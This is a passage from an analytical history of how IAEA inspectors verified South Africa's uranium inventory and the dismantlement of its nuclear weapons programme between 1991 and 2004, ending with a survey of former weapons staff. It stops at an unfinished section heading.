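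The accounts were in better order outside the enrichment plants. The team drew up one balance for the plants that turned HEU into metal and reactor fuel and another for those that made Koeberg fuel from LEU, and both agreed with the inventory. Imports were harder to check because the AEC withheld the shipping documents to protect its suppliers. South Africa had bought natural uranium abroad for the Y-Plant until 1979, and in 1981 it imported some LEU that was not under safeguards. The LEU mattered because an enrichment plant can make much more HEU from LEU than from natural uranium. The AEC said it had used the LEU only for Koeberg fuel, and the team found no sign in its samples that any had gone into the enrichment plants.

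So the IAEA could truthfully report, in the same document, discrepancies at both plants and no evidence that the inventory was incomplete. But with a margin of error this wide, the U-235 balance could hardly have shown that a few bombs' worth of HEU was missing, even if South Africa had hidden it.

### What the plant could have made

Members of the team made four more visits over the following year. Rich, who assessed the enrichment side, says in PNNL's *Estimating HEU Production in South Africa* that a U-235 balance was no use because almost all the material was in the tails. Instead, he asked how much HEU the Y-Plant could reasonably have made, given how it had actually run.

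The team used hand calculators to reconstruct the plant's 15-year operating history. It went through many thousands of records, covering both operation and shutdowns, and the AEC let it take copies of several thousand. It could then estimate the plant's output from the running time and the performance of the stages, minus an allowance for losses.

Checking production against the plant's running time catches a kind of cheating that a material balance misses. If an operator feeds undeclared uranium into a plant and hides both the HEU and the tails, the declared books still balance. South Africa could easily have found the uranium, because it mined a great deal and full safeguards accounting doesn't apply to yellowcake, the crude concentrate that comes from the mines. But making secret HEU takes up running time just as making declared HEU does, and the team had logs of the running time.

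The losses were the delicate part of the accounts because an operator who wanted to hide HEU could exaggerate them. Inspectors don't expect to find a kilogram that they believe the plant lost. The Y-Plant carried its uranium in a gas, uranium hexafluoride, mixed with hydrogen. The two could react with each other, and in August 1979 a runaway reaction stopped HEU production for almost two years. The plant also lost uranium in smaller chemical reactions throughout its life. The AEC gave inspectors technical reports on the problem and access to the scientists who had spent years trying to solve it. Without that help, Rich says, "we would've had no chance".

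He also says he did not know how much HEU South Africa had declared until he had given his own estimate. If he remembers this correctly, it is the best reason to trust the result. With so many assumptions to make about losses, an analyst who already knows the expected answer can drift towards it without meaning to. However, the IAEA's report doesn't mention this precaution, so the only evidence for it is his recollection.

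In September 1993 the IAEA announced that rechecking the records had substantially reduced the discrepancy at the Y-Plant. The agency now considered it "reasonable to conclude" that the U-235 in the plant's products and tails was consistent with what had gone in, and that the HEU the plant could have produced was consistent with the amount South Africa had declared.

This goes further than the 1992 report because it makes positive judgements about quantities, whereas finding "no evidence" of a problem could simply reflect poor instruments. The finding on production capacity is the more valuable of the two because it depends much less on the problematic tails. But the IAEA published no figure for the remaining gap, the plant's capacity or the margin of error on either. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether "consistent" means to within ten kilograms or two hundred, and the difference would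 be enough uranium for several bombs.

### The HEU that came back from Armscor

The AEC had supplied HEU to Armscor for the weapons, and both organisations had kept records good enough to compare. The IAEA team audited the transfers and concluded that Armscor had returned all the HEU supplied and that it was under safeguards when the agreement took effect. Armscor's Circle plant had also processed some HEU into an alloy for SAFARI-1 fuel, and a second audit found that this had been returned too.

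The audit could cover only recorded deliveries. It is good evidence that Armscor did not keep any of the recorded HEU, but it would have missed any HEU that the AEC passed on without recording. Only the estimate of the plant's total output could have revealed such a transfer. The audit would also not be easy to repeat. Demetrius, who led the team, recalls in PNNL's series that after the inspectors had finished their cross-checks, they filled big trucks with the weapons programme's papers, drove them into the desert and burned them. He doesn't specify whether the HEU transfer records were among them.

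Olli Heinonen's 2014 Belfer Center paper, *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, gives a confusing account of this episode. It attributes the 1993 result partly to inspectors adding previously "unreported" HEU from the weapons, which would mean that South Africa's 1991 inventory was seriously incomplete. The IAEA's audit indicates instead that the inventory already included this HEU, but that South Africa had not disclosed where it had been.

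### Cochran's missing hundred kilograms

The declared stock alone suggested a weapons program. Demetrius says nobody makes as much HEU as the team found just to fuel SAFARI-1. Cochran's estimates support this. He puts the declared stock at about 660 kilograms of U-235 in HEU and the reactor's use at about 3.6 kilograms a year at its usual power, so the stock would have lasted some 180 years. Demetrius says he was relieved when de Klerk finally admitted to the weapons, because otherwise the IAEA would have had to reveal them.

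Until then the IAEA had kept quiet. Its rules forbid it to publish confidential safeguards information, and according to ISIS the South African government also insisted on strict confidentiality. The press found out about the weapon-grade uranium anyway. In late 1992 the ANC charged that the government might have hidden some material. Even after de Klerk's speech the AEC would not publish the size of the stock. It argued that publication would not serve non-proliferation, since all the HEU was in one place. Cochran found this unconvincing, because everybody already knew the site held at least six bombs' worth.

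Cochran tried to estimate the gap from what officials had disclosed. The AEC had said that its uncertainty of 526 kilograms was over five times the "actual discrepancy". He reasoned that the discrepancy must therefore be less than 105 kilograms, and that it was probably more than 88, because otherwise the AEC would have said six times. That is about four significant quantities of U-235, or enough for two more bombs by his estimate.

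Cochran then estimated total production from the tails. He started with the 371 tonnes and subtracted what the plant would have generated while starting up and while making fuel for SAFARI-1 and Koeberg. The remaining 295 tonnes or so implied about 758 kilograms of U-235 in HEU. Subtracting the discrepancy left about 662 kilograms, presumably the amount South Africa had declared, which was enough for about a dozen Hiroshima-type bombs. South Africa said it had built six and had barely enough HEU for those. Cochran suspected that the rest of the HEU was less enriched than the weapon-makers wanted but probably still usable.

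The AEC attributed the discrepancy to U-235 left in the tails. Cochran agreed that this was possible, but pointed out that better measurements could as easily widen the gap as close it, and that for the time being only South Africa knew whether it had hidden any HEU. He wanted the IAEA or the United States to reduce the uncertainty, and suggested that Washington accept a South African offer to measure the tails more accurately.

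Cochran is right about the statistics, but the hundred-kilogram figure is weakly supported. The lower figure depends on a guess about how an official would have phrased a boast, and Cochran concedes in a note that the true gap could be smaller. He got his figure for the declared stock by subtracting one estimate from another, so it can't be used to check what South Africa declared. The AEC's figures come from a talk that Stumpf gave in July 1993, two months before the IAEA reported that it had narrowed the gap, so they may describe the gap either before or after it was narrowed. Near the end, Cochran also calls the 526 kilograms an "inventory difference", but it is the margin of error and is at least five times larger than any gap he has inferred.

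Cochran's biggest omission is the IAEA's reconstruction of what the enrichment plant could have made, which avoided the problem he describes. On balance, that reconstruction makes a hidden stock unlikely. It would be much more persuasive if the IAEA published the numbers, so his complaint about secrecy still stands.

Stumpf defended the outcome in 1995, saying that the tails contained far more U-235 than the HEU did and that the IAEA had spent 21 months comparing the operating records with the declared output before giving a positive verdict. He also complained that South Africa had come under heavy and unnecessary international pressure during the investigation, enough to have derailed the process in other circumstances. It is difficult to feel much sympathy, because his government was still hiding the weapons programme for most of those 21 months. People who suspected a bomb programme were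 right, though those who suspected hidden uranium were probably wrong.

### Loose ends

The 1993 report left the Z-Plant's discrepancy unresolved and gave it a lower priority. This was sensible because, according to Cochran, the AEC had configured the Z-Plant so that it could not enrich uranium beyond 5%, well short of anything usable in a weapon. Hidden LEU would have given someone with another enrichment plant a head start toward weapons-grade uranium, but the Y-Plant had closed and its high-enrichment stages were gone. The IAEA planned to pursue the discrepancy alongside its regular inspections.

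The waste took longest to account for. Uranium had collected in filters and on discarded equipment, and its U-235 had to be included in the balance. The AEC had accumulated thousands of drums of this waste on a hill. Measuring every drum was impractical, so the inspectors wanted a random sample, but a properly random sample would eventually include drums that were hard to reach, such as the last one in the last row. Cobras and pythons also lived among the drums. Demetrius says that people did the best they could.

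Kelley writes that the IAEA had officially finished verifying the correctness of the initial inventory by 1995, citing *Nuclear verification in South Africa*, an article by three IAEA officials (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995). Work to characterise some of the HEU waste continued until 2012. He regards this as an accounting problem that has no bearing on whether the weapons programme might come back.

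In September 2002 South Africa adopted an Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider information and access than the standard safeguards agreement. When a state has both agreements, the IAEA can draw what it calls the "broader conclusion", a yearly finding that all of the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. It first drew this conclusion for South Africa in its statement for 2010, nineteen years after the country submitted its inventory. Work on the HEU waste would continue for another two years, so the IAEA evidently didn't think the drums could conceal anything important.

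The broader conclusion sounds more definite than "reasonable to conclude", but inspectors still reach it by looking, finding nothing and inferring that nothing is there. The Belfer Center study quotes the IAEA's statement for 2010, which based the conclusion on finding "no indication" that declared material had been diverted or that undeclared material or activities existed. The inference had become stronger since 1992 mainly because inspectors could look in more places and had been looking for longer.

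### What it takes to check completeness

In the early 1990s the IAEA was still settling its vocabulary. Former inspectors in PNNL's series remember working out the phrase "correctness and completeness" in the office of Hans Blix, the agency's head, and debating whether a declaration had to be complete to be correct. They decided that the two were separate. Checking completeness was a much larger job, and Iraq had just shown why it was needed by running a secret nuclear programme in breach of its safeguards agreement.

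The IAEA already had a tool for this, the special inspection, which lets it demand access beyond routine inspections, but it almost never used it. Kelley counts two minor exceptions in about 50 years, in Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993, and blames the diplomatic crisis that such a demand can set off. Stumpf, writing from the inspected country's side, also noted that special inspections easily turn confrontational. South Africa avoided the issue by inviting inspectors to go "anywhere, any time, any place - within reason".

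The IAEA approved the model text of the Additional Protocol in 1997, and the PNNL series traces it to experience in Iraq, North Korea and South Africa. Iraq and North Korea resisted inspectors, while South Africa cooperated. In South Africa, inspectors learned how much they could establish if a state let them go where they asked and talk to the people who had run the plant. Demetrius came to think that access mattered more than anything else. The protocol gives inspectors more power to ask questions and visit suspicious facilities, so states that sign it must allow some of what South Africa offered voluntarily.

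Access alone would not have been enough to establish how much HEU the Y-Plant had made, however. Inspectors could not determine the amount from the tails, and by 1991 the plant was shut and partly dismantled. The estimate depended on operating logs that the AEC could have thrown away years earlier, and on engineers who were willing to explain what had gone wrong at the plant. A state that wants to hide some HEU, or that simply discards its records after five years, could let inspectors into every building and still leave them unable to say how much it once made.

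## What inspectors saw at the sites, and what they were not told

While the IAEA team was reviewing the uranium records in 1992, it toured the country to check whether South Africa had declared all its nuclear installations. Two of the sites it visited had belonged to the weapons programme, but nobody told the inspectors.

### A workshop and an empty laboratory

The IAEA team asked to see Vastrap, the test site in the Kalahari, because of information it had received. The air force was by then using the area as a target range. The inspectors found a corrugated-metal building about twenty metres wide, with a large concrete ramp on the floor at one side. Officials said the air force used it for storage and as a workshop. The team took environmental samples, tiny traces of material that a laboratory can examine for signs of nuclear work. The IAEA then reported "no evidence" that anyone had tested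 nuclear explosive devices there.

The building was almost certainly the shed that Armscor built over a test shaft in the late 1980s. Kelley writes that the South Africans passed it off as a garage and hid the top of the shaft under a stand for draining engine oil. He dates this to 1993, but it must have happened in 1992, because a cover story would have been pointless after de Klerk disclosed the weapons program. Kelley says the inspectors found the shaft anyway, but not when, and the IAEA didn't mention a shaft in its 1992 report.

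The IAEA's finding was literally correct. South Africa dug shafts at Vastrap for a nuclear test but never exploded a device there, so there was no radioactive debris for the samples to contain.

The other place was Building 5000, on the edge of the Pelindaba site. The AEC described it as a general-purpose critical facility, where reactor engineers bring nuclear material to the verge of a chain reaction to measure how it behaves. The AEC said the group running it had abandoned the building in the early 1980s. The inspectors saw an unoccupied building, apparently unused for many years, with some redundant equipment and a little radioactive waste inside.

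Nearly all of this was true, but the officials left out the purpose of the experiments. According to Kelley, the reactor group had designed the early weapons, and in about 1979 it used Building 5000 to check the computer codes behind them. The team took samples here too, but the IAEA did not publish the results. A trace of HEU would hardly have revealed the weapons work, since a critical facility might well use HEU and South Africa had already declared that it made some.

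The AEC also told the team that it had picked a site near Mossel Bay, on the Cape coast, for a research reactor and later dropped the project. The inspectors didn't visit the site, because nobody had built anything there. A year later the IAEA described a site near Mossel Bay, presumably the same one, where the weapons programme had planned a reactor able to make plutonium and tritium.

South Africa let the inspectors into every place they asked to see, including Vastrap in 1992, but they still could not report what the shed there was for. Officials had told them its purpose by the time they returned in 1993.

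### What South Africa had to declare

The false or partial stories did not affect the uranium declaration, which held up and in which South Africa did not have to explain what the HEU had been for. South Africa's safeguards obligations were even narrower before 1991. According to Kelley, inspectors then regularly visited only the SAFARI-1 reactor, a neighbouring complex for handling radioactive material, and the Koeberg power station, and never found any weapons work there.

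The 1991 agreement covered all nuclear material and the facilities that held it. The Circle no longer held any HEU by then, and neither the Circle nor Advena appears in the IAEA's 1992 lists of declared and visited sites. If Kelley is right that the weapons, complete except for their HEU, stayed in storage at the Circle until 1993, then they were about 15 kilometres away while inspectors checked Pelindaba in 1992. No safeguards rule required anyone to mention the weapons. But telling inspectors that the Vastrap shed was a workshop was more than an omission, even if the air force did store things in it.

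Few specialists can have been fooled about the general picture. Frank Pabian, an analyst at the American weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, had followed the programme for more than twenty years. In *South Africa's Nuclear Weapon Program* (1995), he recalls that South Africa's ability to make HEU had been public knowledge since the late 1970s. The country had stayed outside the NPT all that time, and the discovery of the Kalahari site in 1977 had removed most remaining doubts. But outsiders didn't know how far the programme had gone. The ANC and others argued that joining the treaty was not enough, and pointed to Iraq and North Korea, which had also joined.

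In September 1992 the IAEA reported no evidence of undeclared material or facilities, while much of the outside world believed, correctly, that South Africa had built bombs. The two don't conflict, because the member states had asked the IAEA whether the inventory was complete, and an inventory of nuclear material can be complete without showing what the material was used for.

### Guests with a questionnaire

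Two members of the team were at the AEC on uranium business when de Klerk made his speech on 24 March 1993, and they got a first look at some of the weapons sites the next day. Teams of about a dozen people followed in late April, June and August.

The inspectors came by invitation, on what Kelley calls "transparency visits", which a state allows voluntarily, beyond its legal duties. No UN resolution backed the visits, and the inspectors could only look, ask questions and report what they saw. According to a note from the time in PNNL's archive, the IAEA had never had such a task before.

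The first meetings were tense. Most of the inspectors had spent nearly two years in Iraq, where they had grown used to lies and obstruction. The South Africans had watched the same inspectors blow up Iraqi buildings and did not want the same treatment. Kelley says each side accepted the other within a day or two. The inspectors drove rental cars and stayed in ordinary hotels they chose themselves, which would have been unthinkable in Iraq.

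According to the IAEA, inspectors saw the vaults at the Circle where Armscor had kept the weapons, another vault built for the weapons at an ammunition depot, and an abandoned coal mine where the first device had been kept for a time. They also interviewed the people who had run the programme and matched the identification numbers on surviving parts against the log books.

Most of the effort, hundreds of person-days, went into the uranium. Kelley spent about 30 person-days in the field checking South Africa's claim that it had built and destroyed nuclear weapons. Because of his clearance, he conducted every interview that touched on weapon designs, with some help in June from a Russian contractor. He was also bound not to share design information with the IAEA, so he gave its director general a summary of his findings without the details. This sensibly kept bomb designs away from inspectors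 from non-nuclear states, but it meant that the IAEA's verdict on the weapons rested on the judgement of one man, whose reasoning nobody else on its staff could check.

The inspectors found some things for themselves, including a small testing bunker on a military range near Potchefstroom, which the Circle's engineers had built in 1985 for work on implosion. A laboratory found traces of HEU on a metal fragment that an inspector had taken from the site. This was unexpected at a range for conventional explosives, and it could have meant that someone had blown up a device containing HEU. The inspectors questioned the South Africans without saying what they had found. The South Africans explained that the Circle had machined the metal parts on the same lathes as its HEU, which would account for the traces. Kelley hopes that the questions weren't leading. If they weren't, the explanation is unusually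 good evidence of honesty, because it would have been hard for the South Africans to tailor an answer without knowing why they were being asked.

At Somchem, the explosives factory where the early weapons work had taken place, the inspectors learned of a small project to use depleted uranium against armour. This surprised and greatly embarrassed their guides from Armscor and the foreign ministry. The AEC had been casting and machining the metal without higher authorities knowing. The inspectors visited the range where the munitions had been tested and found no link to the bomb. But because officials can only declare what they know about, and so few people had an overview of the weapons programme, an honest declaration could still have had gaps.

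### The subjects that were off limits

South Africa and the IAEA agreed in advance to exclude two subjects from the inspections. Inspectors could not investigate foreign suppliers of equipment, materials, computer codes or expertise, because the purchases had broken sanctions and might lead to prosecutions. They also could not ask about the aircraft and missiles that might have carried the weapons, because the answers could have revealed South Africa's conventional military strength.

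Kelley considers both restrictions reasonable and says that they did not get in the way. That seems right for judging whether South Africa had dismantled its bombs, since an inspector can count the weapons without knowing who sold the furnaces. But the exclusion of suppliers matters more for judging whether the country could build bombs again, because a list of firms willing to break sanctions is part of a weapons capability. The exclusion also concealed some of the technical know-how. Staff at Somchem would not name the computer codes they used to model explosions, on the grounds that the codes had come from abroad.

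South Africa offered its missile programme to the United States, whose personnel destroyed much of it. At Somchem, they partly filled the casting pits with concrete so that only small rocket motors would fit. No international body checked this work, because no equivalent of the IAEA exists for missiles.

Accounts differ on whether South Africa ever refused the inspectors access. The IAEA recorded that the authorities arranged access to every facility the team asked to visit, and Kelley wrote in 2023 that they had granted all requests. But in his 2020 account, he describes a refusal at Somchem. The managers there were not quite ready, so they showed the inspectors a publicity film in a conference room. The inspectors noticed that one workshop in the film used methods also suited to making gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it at very high speed. They asked to see the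 workshop. The managers left and returned with a foreign ministry official, and the request was refused because centrifuges lay outside the scope of the weapons investigation.

The refusal is easier to believe than the later summary, because Kelley remembers it in such detail. He regards it as one of several chances the IAEA missed to follow up on South Africa's centrifuges. The agency's 1992 team had toured the AEC's centrifuge laboratories, seen rotors and test stands, and visited the hall where the AEC had planned to install 48 machines, but nobody seems to have traced the parts back to the factory. The inspectors were guests, without the legal right of entry that might have let them insist.

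### How broken is broken?

The inspectors also needed a rule for deciding when South Africa had damaged something enough. The IAEA told the government that a weapon component counted as destroyed if:

- nobody could any longer measure or reproduce its critical dimensions
- nobody could recognise what it had been for
- or nobody could restore it faster or more cheaply than they could redesign or rebuild it.

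The last condition compares repair with a fresh start. Engineers can nearly always repair something if they spend enough, so "beyond repair" is not a workable standard. Inspectors can stop once repair would cost as much as starting again, because further damage would not add to the cost of a future programme.

The IAEA and South Africa agreed that the test shafts would count as useless once restoring them was harder or more expensive than building new ones. Armscor drew up a plan with suggestions from the IAEA, and work began in June 1993. The film in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Rendering Useless of South African Test Shafts by ARMSCOR* (1993) dates from 2 June and shows the drilling through the concrete covers and the filling of the shafts with sand, scrap metal and cement. After some practical difficulties, Armscor finished the job between 26 and 30 July while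 inspectors watched. It had set reinforced concrete plugs at several depths. The team returned on 11 August and agreed that the shafts were useless.

The site had tonnes of sand, but it lay in a nature reserve, so environmental rules required Armscor to truck sand in from Upington. Earlier, when the South Africans capped one of the shafts, birds and rodents had run across the wet concrete, and the South Africans had photographed the tracks. Kelley notes that the tracks would have shown whether anybody had secretly replaced the cap, much like the seals the IAEA puts on containers.

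The shafts clearly pass the test, and their closing was one of the best-witnessed parts of the dismantlement, but they were one of the least important parts of the capability. A later government wouldn't need a shaft to build a gun-type bomb. By Kelley's account, the first shaft took about thirteen months to construct with obsolete drilling equipment from the mining industry. A government that wanted a new one would therefore need about a year and a drilling rig, in a country with many mining engineers.

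The machine tools fail the test, because a lathe that once shaped bomb parts can do the same job again without any restoration. The IAEA did not apply the test to them. It expected South Africa to destroy equipment that was specific to weapons and convert the rest to peaceful use, so workers decontaminated the machine tools and made them available to industry. In Iraq, by contrast, the agency had supervised the destruction of specialised equipment worth millions of dollars. One reason for the difference is that many of South Africa's tools were ordinary ones that the country could easily have bought again. The other is trust, which Kelley says always affects how disarmament works in practice.

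Conversion is a much weaker condition than destruction because it describes only a machine's current use. For example, the Circle had built a press to make heavy metal parts for its bombs. After the programme ended, another Armscor plant used the press to make electrical components, which was the sort of conversion the IAEA had in mind. Kelley reports that inspectors later discovered it had also produced magnets of a size and strength used in enrichment centrifuges. The Circle was making them in 1993, the year of the visits. Kelley thinks the magnets may have benefited the smuggling network of A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist who supplied centrifuge technology to Libya and Iran.

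### What the test leaves out

The IAEA's definition has a gap even for weapon components, because its three conditions are joined by "or" and a part has to meet only one. Armscor's engineers had cut up some large parts so thoroughly that nobody would bother to repair them, which satisfies the condition on cost. But Kelley thought the pieces could still serve as models for a new programme, so they would fail if the IAEA had required all three conditions. The inspectors evidently saw the problem, which would explain why they separately advised destroying such parts completely.

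More fundamentally, the test compares repairing a component with rebuilding it, and assumes that the country can rebuild. Suppose that repairing a damaged component would take six months. If the original engineers have left and a new team would need two years to make another, the component does not count as destroyed, because repair is faster. If the original engineers are still there and could make another in four months, the same component counts as destroyed. (These figures are invented, and in practice skilled people would also make repairs faster.) So the more expertise a country keeps, the more easily its hardware passes the test. The test can show that the wreckage is worthless, but it does not measure how far the country is from a new bomb.

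The test also applies only to things that had belonged to the programme. In 1993 Somchem had no known connection with nuclear weapons, yet Kelley found it far more interesting than the Circle or Advena as a starting point for a future programme. It had test facilities, computer codes and experienced staff. The inspectors listed its testing equipment but left it in place, because they had no grounds for removing it.

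Forden (2022), in talking points for a British conference on irreversible disarmament, separates two requirements: verifying the disarmament and preventing the country from reversing it. The IAEA's test of destruction is almost entirely about verification. Sand and concrete in a shaft prove that South Africa gave up that shaft, but they would do little to stop a government that wanted another.

### How far the result depended on goodwill

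Verification of the weapons depended almost entirely on goodwill. Inspectors could compare the declared uranium with an estimate of what the Y-Plant could have made, but they had no such independent figure for the number of weapon casings or firing sets. South African officials supplied the log books, the surviving parts, the list of sites and the people to interview, so agreement among these sources showed mainly that the story was consistent. Von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos acknowledge that even the uranium work needed extensive help from the authorities.

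Inspectors in South Africa had hardly any legal powers, yet they had a clear picture of the dismantlement within six months. In Iraq, inspectors had the backing of the Security Council and could demand to see any place, person or document, but they struggled for years to get information from an uncooperative government. Legal powers can make up for some lack of cooperation, but slowly and at great expense.

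South African officials were helpful on whatever subjects the government had decided to be open about, so their helpfulness on one subject was poor evidence of honesty on another. In 1992 the AEC was opening its archives and explaining the chemistry of its losses while officials passed off a test shaft as a workshop. In 1993 the government was frank about the bombs but still did not disclose who had sold it equipment. The 1993 account is believable because by then the government had a strong interest in being believed. The end of apartheid was a year or two away, and the government wanted an outside body to confirm that the weapons were gone.

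### The end of special monitoring

In September 1993 the IAEA said it had found "no indication" that any sensitive components remained in usable form, apart from those converted to other uses. It planned to rely in future on a standing invitation from South Africa, which gave it full access to any site associated with the former weapons programme and let it request access to other sites case by case. The invitation rested on government policy, so a later government could presumably have withdrawn it. The Additional Protocol of 2002 gave some of this access a legal basis.

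For about a decade the IAEA monitored certain machine tools and presses as they spread through South African industry. In 2004 it sent a special mission back to the main sites, including Pelindaba, the Circle, Advena and Somchem. Inspectors re-examined the equipment, interviewed staff and found that the programme's equipment had gone to other industries. They saw no nuclear activity at the sites that might have supported a new programme. The IAEA then ended the special monitoring. Kelley defends the decision, saying that the safeguards agreement did not require the monitoring, that the money was better spent elsewhere, and that South Africa was unlikely to recreate such primitive bombs. The last reason is a judgement about South Africa's intentions, which inspectors can't determine by examining machine tools.

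By the time of the 2004 mission, the IAEA could no longer find most of its files from the 1993 visits. It had kept those files from member states because it had lost control of the Iraq inspections to outsiders and was determined to keep control of the South African ones. It made the inspectors hand in everything they had, while national delegations in Vienna tried to get the findings out of them over dinner. The inspectors who re-examined the equipment in 2004 may therefore have had little to compare it with except the published summaries and the memories of colleagues who had been there in 1993.

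## What became of the people who built the weapons

The inspectors who came in 1993 interviewed the people who had built the bombs, but no one was responsible for finding out where those people went next. The first systematic attempt to do so was the University of Pretoria's *Proliferation Risk Assessment of Former Nuclear Explosives/Weapons Program Personnel* (2007), a survey by André Buys, a professor of engineering management. He wanted to know how likely former staff were to pass their knowledge to another state or to terrorists.

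Buys counted as programme staff only those who had worked directly on the explosives, and estimated that there were about 400 of them between 1970 and 1993. They came from the AEC's reactor development division, which designed the first device in the 1970s, and from the Circle and Advena. He left out Armscor's other staff, the rest of the AEC, and the Uranium Enrichment Corporation (UCOR), the state company that ran the Y-Plant until it merged into the AEC in 1982. Leaving out the enrichment staff turned out to matter, although the boundary is sensible for a study of bomb-makers.

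He had a list of 295 names and contact details for 272 of them, though he does not explain how he compiled the list. He sent out the questionnaire on 26 March 2004, mostly by e-mail. Fourteen copies bounced. Of the 258 that arrived, 125 came back by the end of June, a response rate of 48%. He discarded seven from people who had joined the reactor division after its weapons work ended, which left 118 respondents, or about 30% of the estimated total.

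Because the respondents had selected themselves, Buys calculated his margin of error as if there were only 59 of them. The margin is 13 percentage points either way for an answer near 50%, and smaller for answers near 0% or 100%. The adjustment is prudent, but it only allows for more random error and can't correct for people with something to hide throwing the questionnaire away. Buys also compared the share of men among the respondents (87%) with the share on his list (81%) to check whether the respondents were typical, and found no statistically significant difference. Sex was the only characteristic he could check, and it has little to do with who would reply honestly.

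Buys joined the AEC in 1971, managed the Circle from 1981, and held senior posts in the Armscor group from 1987 until the late 1990s, so many of the people he surveyed had worked under him. Each questionnaire carried a reference number that he could match to a name. His past probably explains the high response rate, since engineers sworn to secrecy were unlikely to reply to a stranger. It also means that many respondents were telling a former boss whether they held a grudge. But Buys rated the risk from former staff as "moderate to high" and criticised the way their employers had treated them, so the results don't look slanted in the programme's favour.

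### Who they were

On average, staff joined the programme at nearly 30, stayed seven and a half years and left at 37, so most had more than half their careers ahead of them. About half had university degrees and 11% had doctorates. Three-quarters had come from government bodies or state-owned companies.

The two workplaces employed different kinds of people. Physicists made up 19% of the respondents from the reactor division but 4% of those from the Circle and Advena. Electrical and electronic engineers made up 6% and 25%, respectively. The reactor division had needed people for nuclear calculations, while the Circle had needed people for safety and control systems.

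Most of the physicists had left weapons work long before de Klerk ended the programme. When Armscor took over, only a small group of key people moved to the Circle, and the AEC put the rest to work on civilian reactors. Kelley writes that Armscor later asked the AEC for help with implosion weapons and received little, because the scientists had found other careers and did not want to return to secret work.

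Only 26% of respondents said they had acquired skills so specific to nuclear explosives that the end of the programme made them obsolete. Buys finds this reassuring, but 26% of 400 is about 100 people, and the question would not have counted anyone whose weapons skills were also useful in another job.

### A bomb factory looks for customers

Most of the staff kept their jobs at first because they were needed to take the weapons apart. Armscor then tried to convert the plant to civilian work and non-nuclear arms. In April 1992 the government moved Armscor's factories, including the former weapons plant, into Denel, a new state-owned company. The whole plant was by then called Advena. The conversion initially looked promising, according to the University of Pretoria study, but the plant closed in 1993.

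Advena began looking for commercial customers at a bad time, because the government was cutting defence spending. Armscor had 26,248 employees in 1989, about 1% of them nuclear weapons staff, and its workforce fell to 21,387 and later to 15,210. Advena was also poorly prepared for commercial work, since it had spent a decade making at most one or two devices a year for a single customer. Some former employees told Buys that managers had stopped commercial projects too early or had misled them about why the plant was closing. One of Advena's leading products, a line of strong magnets, later caused other problems.

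The first large layoffs came in 1991 and the last in 1993. Of the respondents, 38% had been laid off, 31% had transferred within the AEC or the arms group, and 27% had resigned, many of them before the programme ended. Until April 1992 Armscor paid its standard severance of one week's pay for each year of service, and Denel later paid two weeks for each year. Someone with average service received about seven weeks' pay from Armscor or fourteen from Denel.

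About a quarter of respondents were unemployed immediately after leaving. Half of these found work within about six months, but 13% were still looking after four years. Income fell for 44% of all respondents and rose for 22%. It fell for 84% of those who became unemployed, retired or started their own businesses, while 78% of those who went straight to another firm earned at least as much as before.

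Few of the people who lost their jobs got much help in starting again. Only 16% of them said they had retrained, some with an estate agency or a computer company. One respondent mentioned that secret work left gaps in a CV. Kelley reports that some key people and much of the equipment went to Pretoria Metal Pressings, an Armscor factory next door that had never been part of the nuclear programme.

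### The threat of March 1994

Former weapons staff thought they deserved more than other arms workers. The government had given Advena money to wind up the programme, and many of the staff believed it was meant for better severance packages. When Advena spent it on dismantling and conversion instead, one group took Denel to court for unfair labour practices.

In March 1994, a month before the elections that ended white rule, 16 former staff announced that they would reveal what they knew about the programme "to the highest bidder" unless they received packages worth more than a million US dollars in all. Armscor obtained a court injunction and threatened to prosecute them under the secrecy laws. The former staff dropped their threat, and little more came of it.

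Some of the 16 later told Buys in private that the threat had been a bluff to strengthen their bargaining position. They would probably have said so even if it were untrue, because they would otherwise have had to admit planning a serious crime to a man who had been a senior Armscor manager at the time. But their behaviour does fit a bluff, because people who mean to sell bomb secrets don't announce it to a former employer that knows their names and can go to court.

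Even as a bluff, the episode showed a limit of the dismantlement. A year after the government shredded most of the weapons documents, 16 people could still plausibly claim to have something worth selling. Armscor could use its injunction to threaten them with punishment, but it could not erase what they knew.

### How bitter were they?

In the survey, 71% of those who lost their jobs were "very dissatisfied", compared with 19% of those who resigned (6 of 32) and 22% of those who transferred (8 of 37). The better-known figures of 6% for those who resigned and 8% for those who transferred are wrong. They appear in the summary of the University of Pretoria study, where somebody evidently copied numbers of people as percentages.

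Buys also never asked anyone how satisfied they were. He calculated a score for each person by multiplying seven numbers, which covered:

- whether the severance package seemed fair
- whether the person's skills had become obsolete
- how they felt about the end of the programme
- whether they held a grudge
- how long they were unemployed
- how useful their skills were in the next job
- and what happened to their income.

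A neutral answer counted as 1, a bad one as less and a good one as more. Anyone with a score below 0.5 was "very dissatisfied".

Two negative answers can be enough to class someone as "very dissatisfied". A fall in income counts as 0.5 and a sense of loss about the programme as 0.8. Someone who reports both and gives neutral answers to everything else scores 0.4, which puts them in that category even if they thought their package was fair and bore no grudge.

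The comparison between the groups is also partly circular. Only people who lost their jobs answered the question about severance, and they were much more likely to have been unemployed, so the formula gave them lower scores almost automatically. The gap is too wide to be chance, because by Buys's method the margins of error are about 19 points on the 71% and 20 points on the 19%, and the ranges do not overlap. But the gap mostly measures hardship, which is not the same as a wish for revenge.

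The direct answers suggest much less anger. Only 8.5% of respondents, about ten people, said they had left with a grudge. Just over half of those who lost their jobs considered their packages fair. When asked about the end of the programme, 66% said they felt a sense of loss and found it hard to do ordinary work again, and 51% said they were glad because it had been the right decision. Respondents could choose more than one answer. Only 14% thought South Africa should have kept the bomb. Most of these people seem to have been proud of their work and worse off without it, but to have accepted that the programme ended.

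### What they thought they could say

Two-thirds of respondents said they had been briefed on the need for continued secrecy, but they disagreed about what the rule was. Fifty-five percent believed they could disclose nothing about the project, while 20% thought only technical details of design and production were secret. Many could not remember any specific instructions and assumed everything was still top secret. One thought the duty had lasted only until South Africa joined the NPT in 1991. Another reported, "I talk freely but nobody is very interested". A third said that three years after the programme ended he had to sign a form and was told to deny all knowledge of it.

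Buys treats this confusion and financial hardship as the two main sources of risk. He recommends clear, uniform rules, special severance for weapons staff, and a signed agreement never to work for anyone involved in nuclear weapons. Such an agreement would have done little to deter someone already willing to break the criminal law, but it would at least have given everyone the same written rule at almost no cost.

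### What a voluntary survey can show

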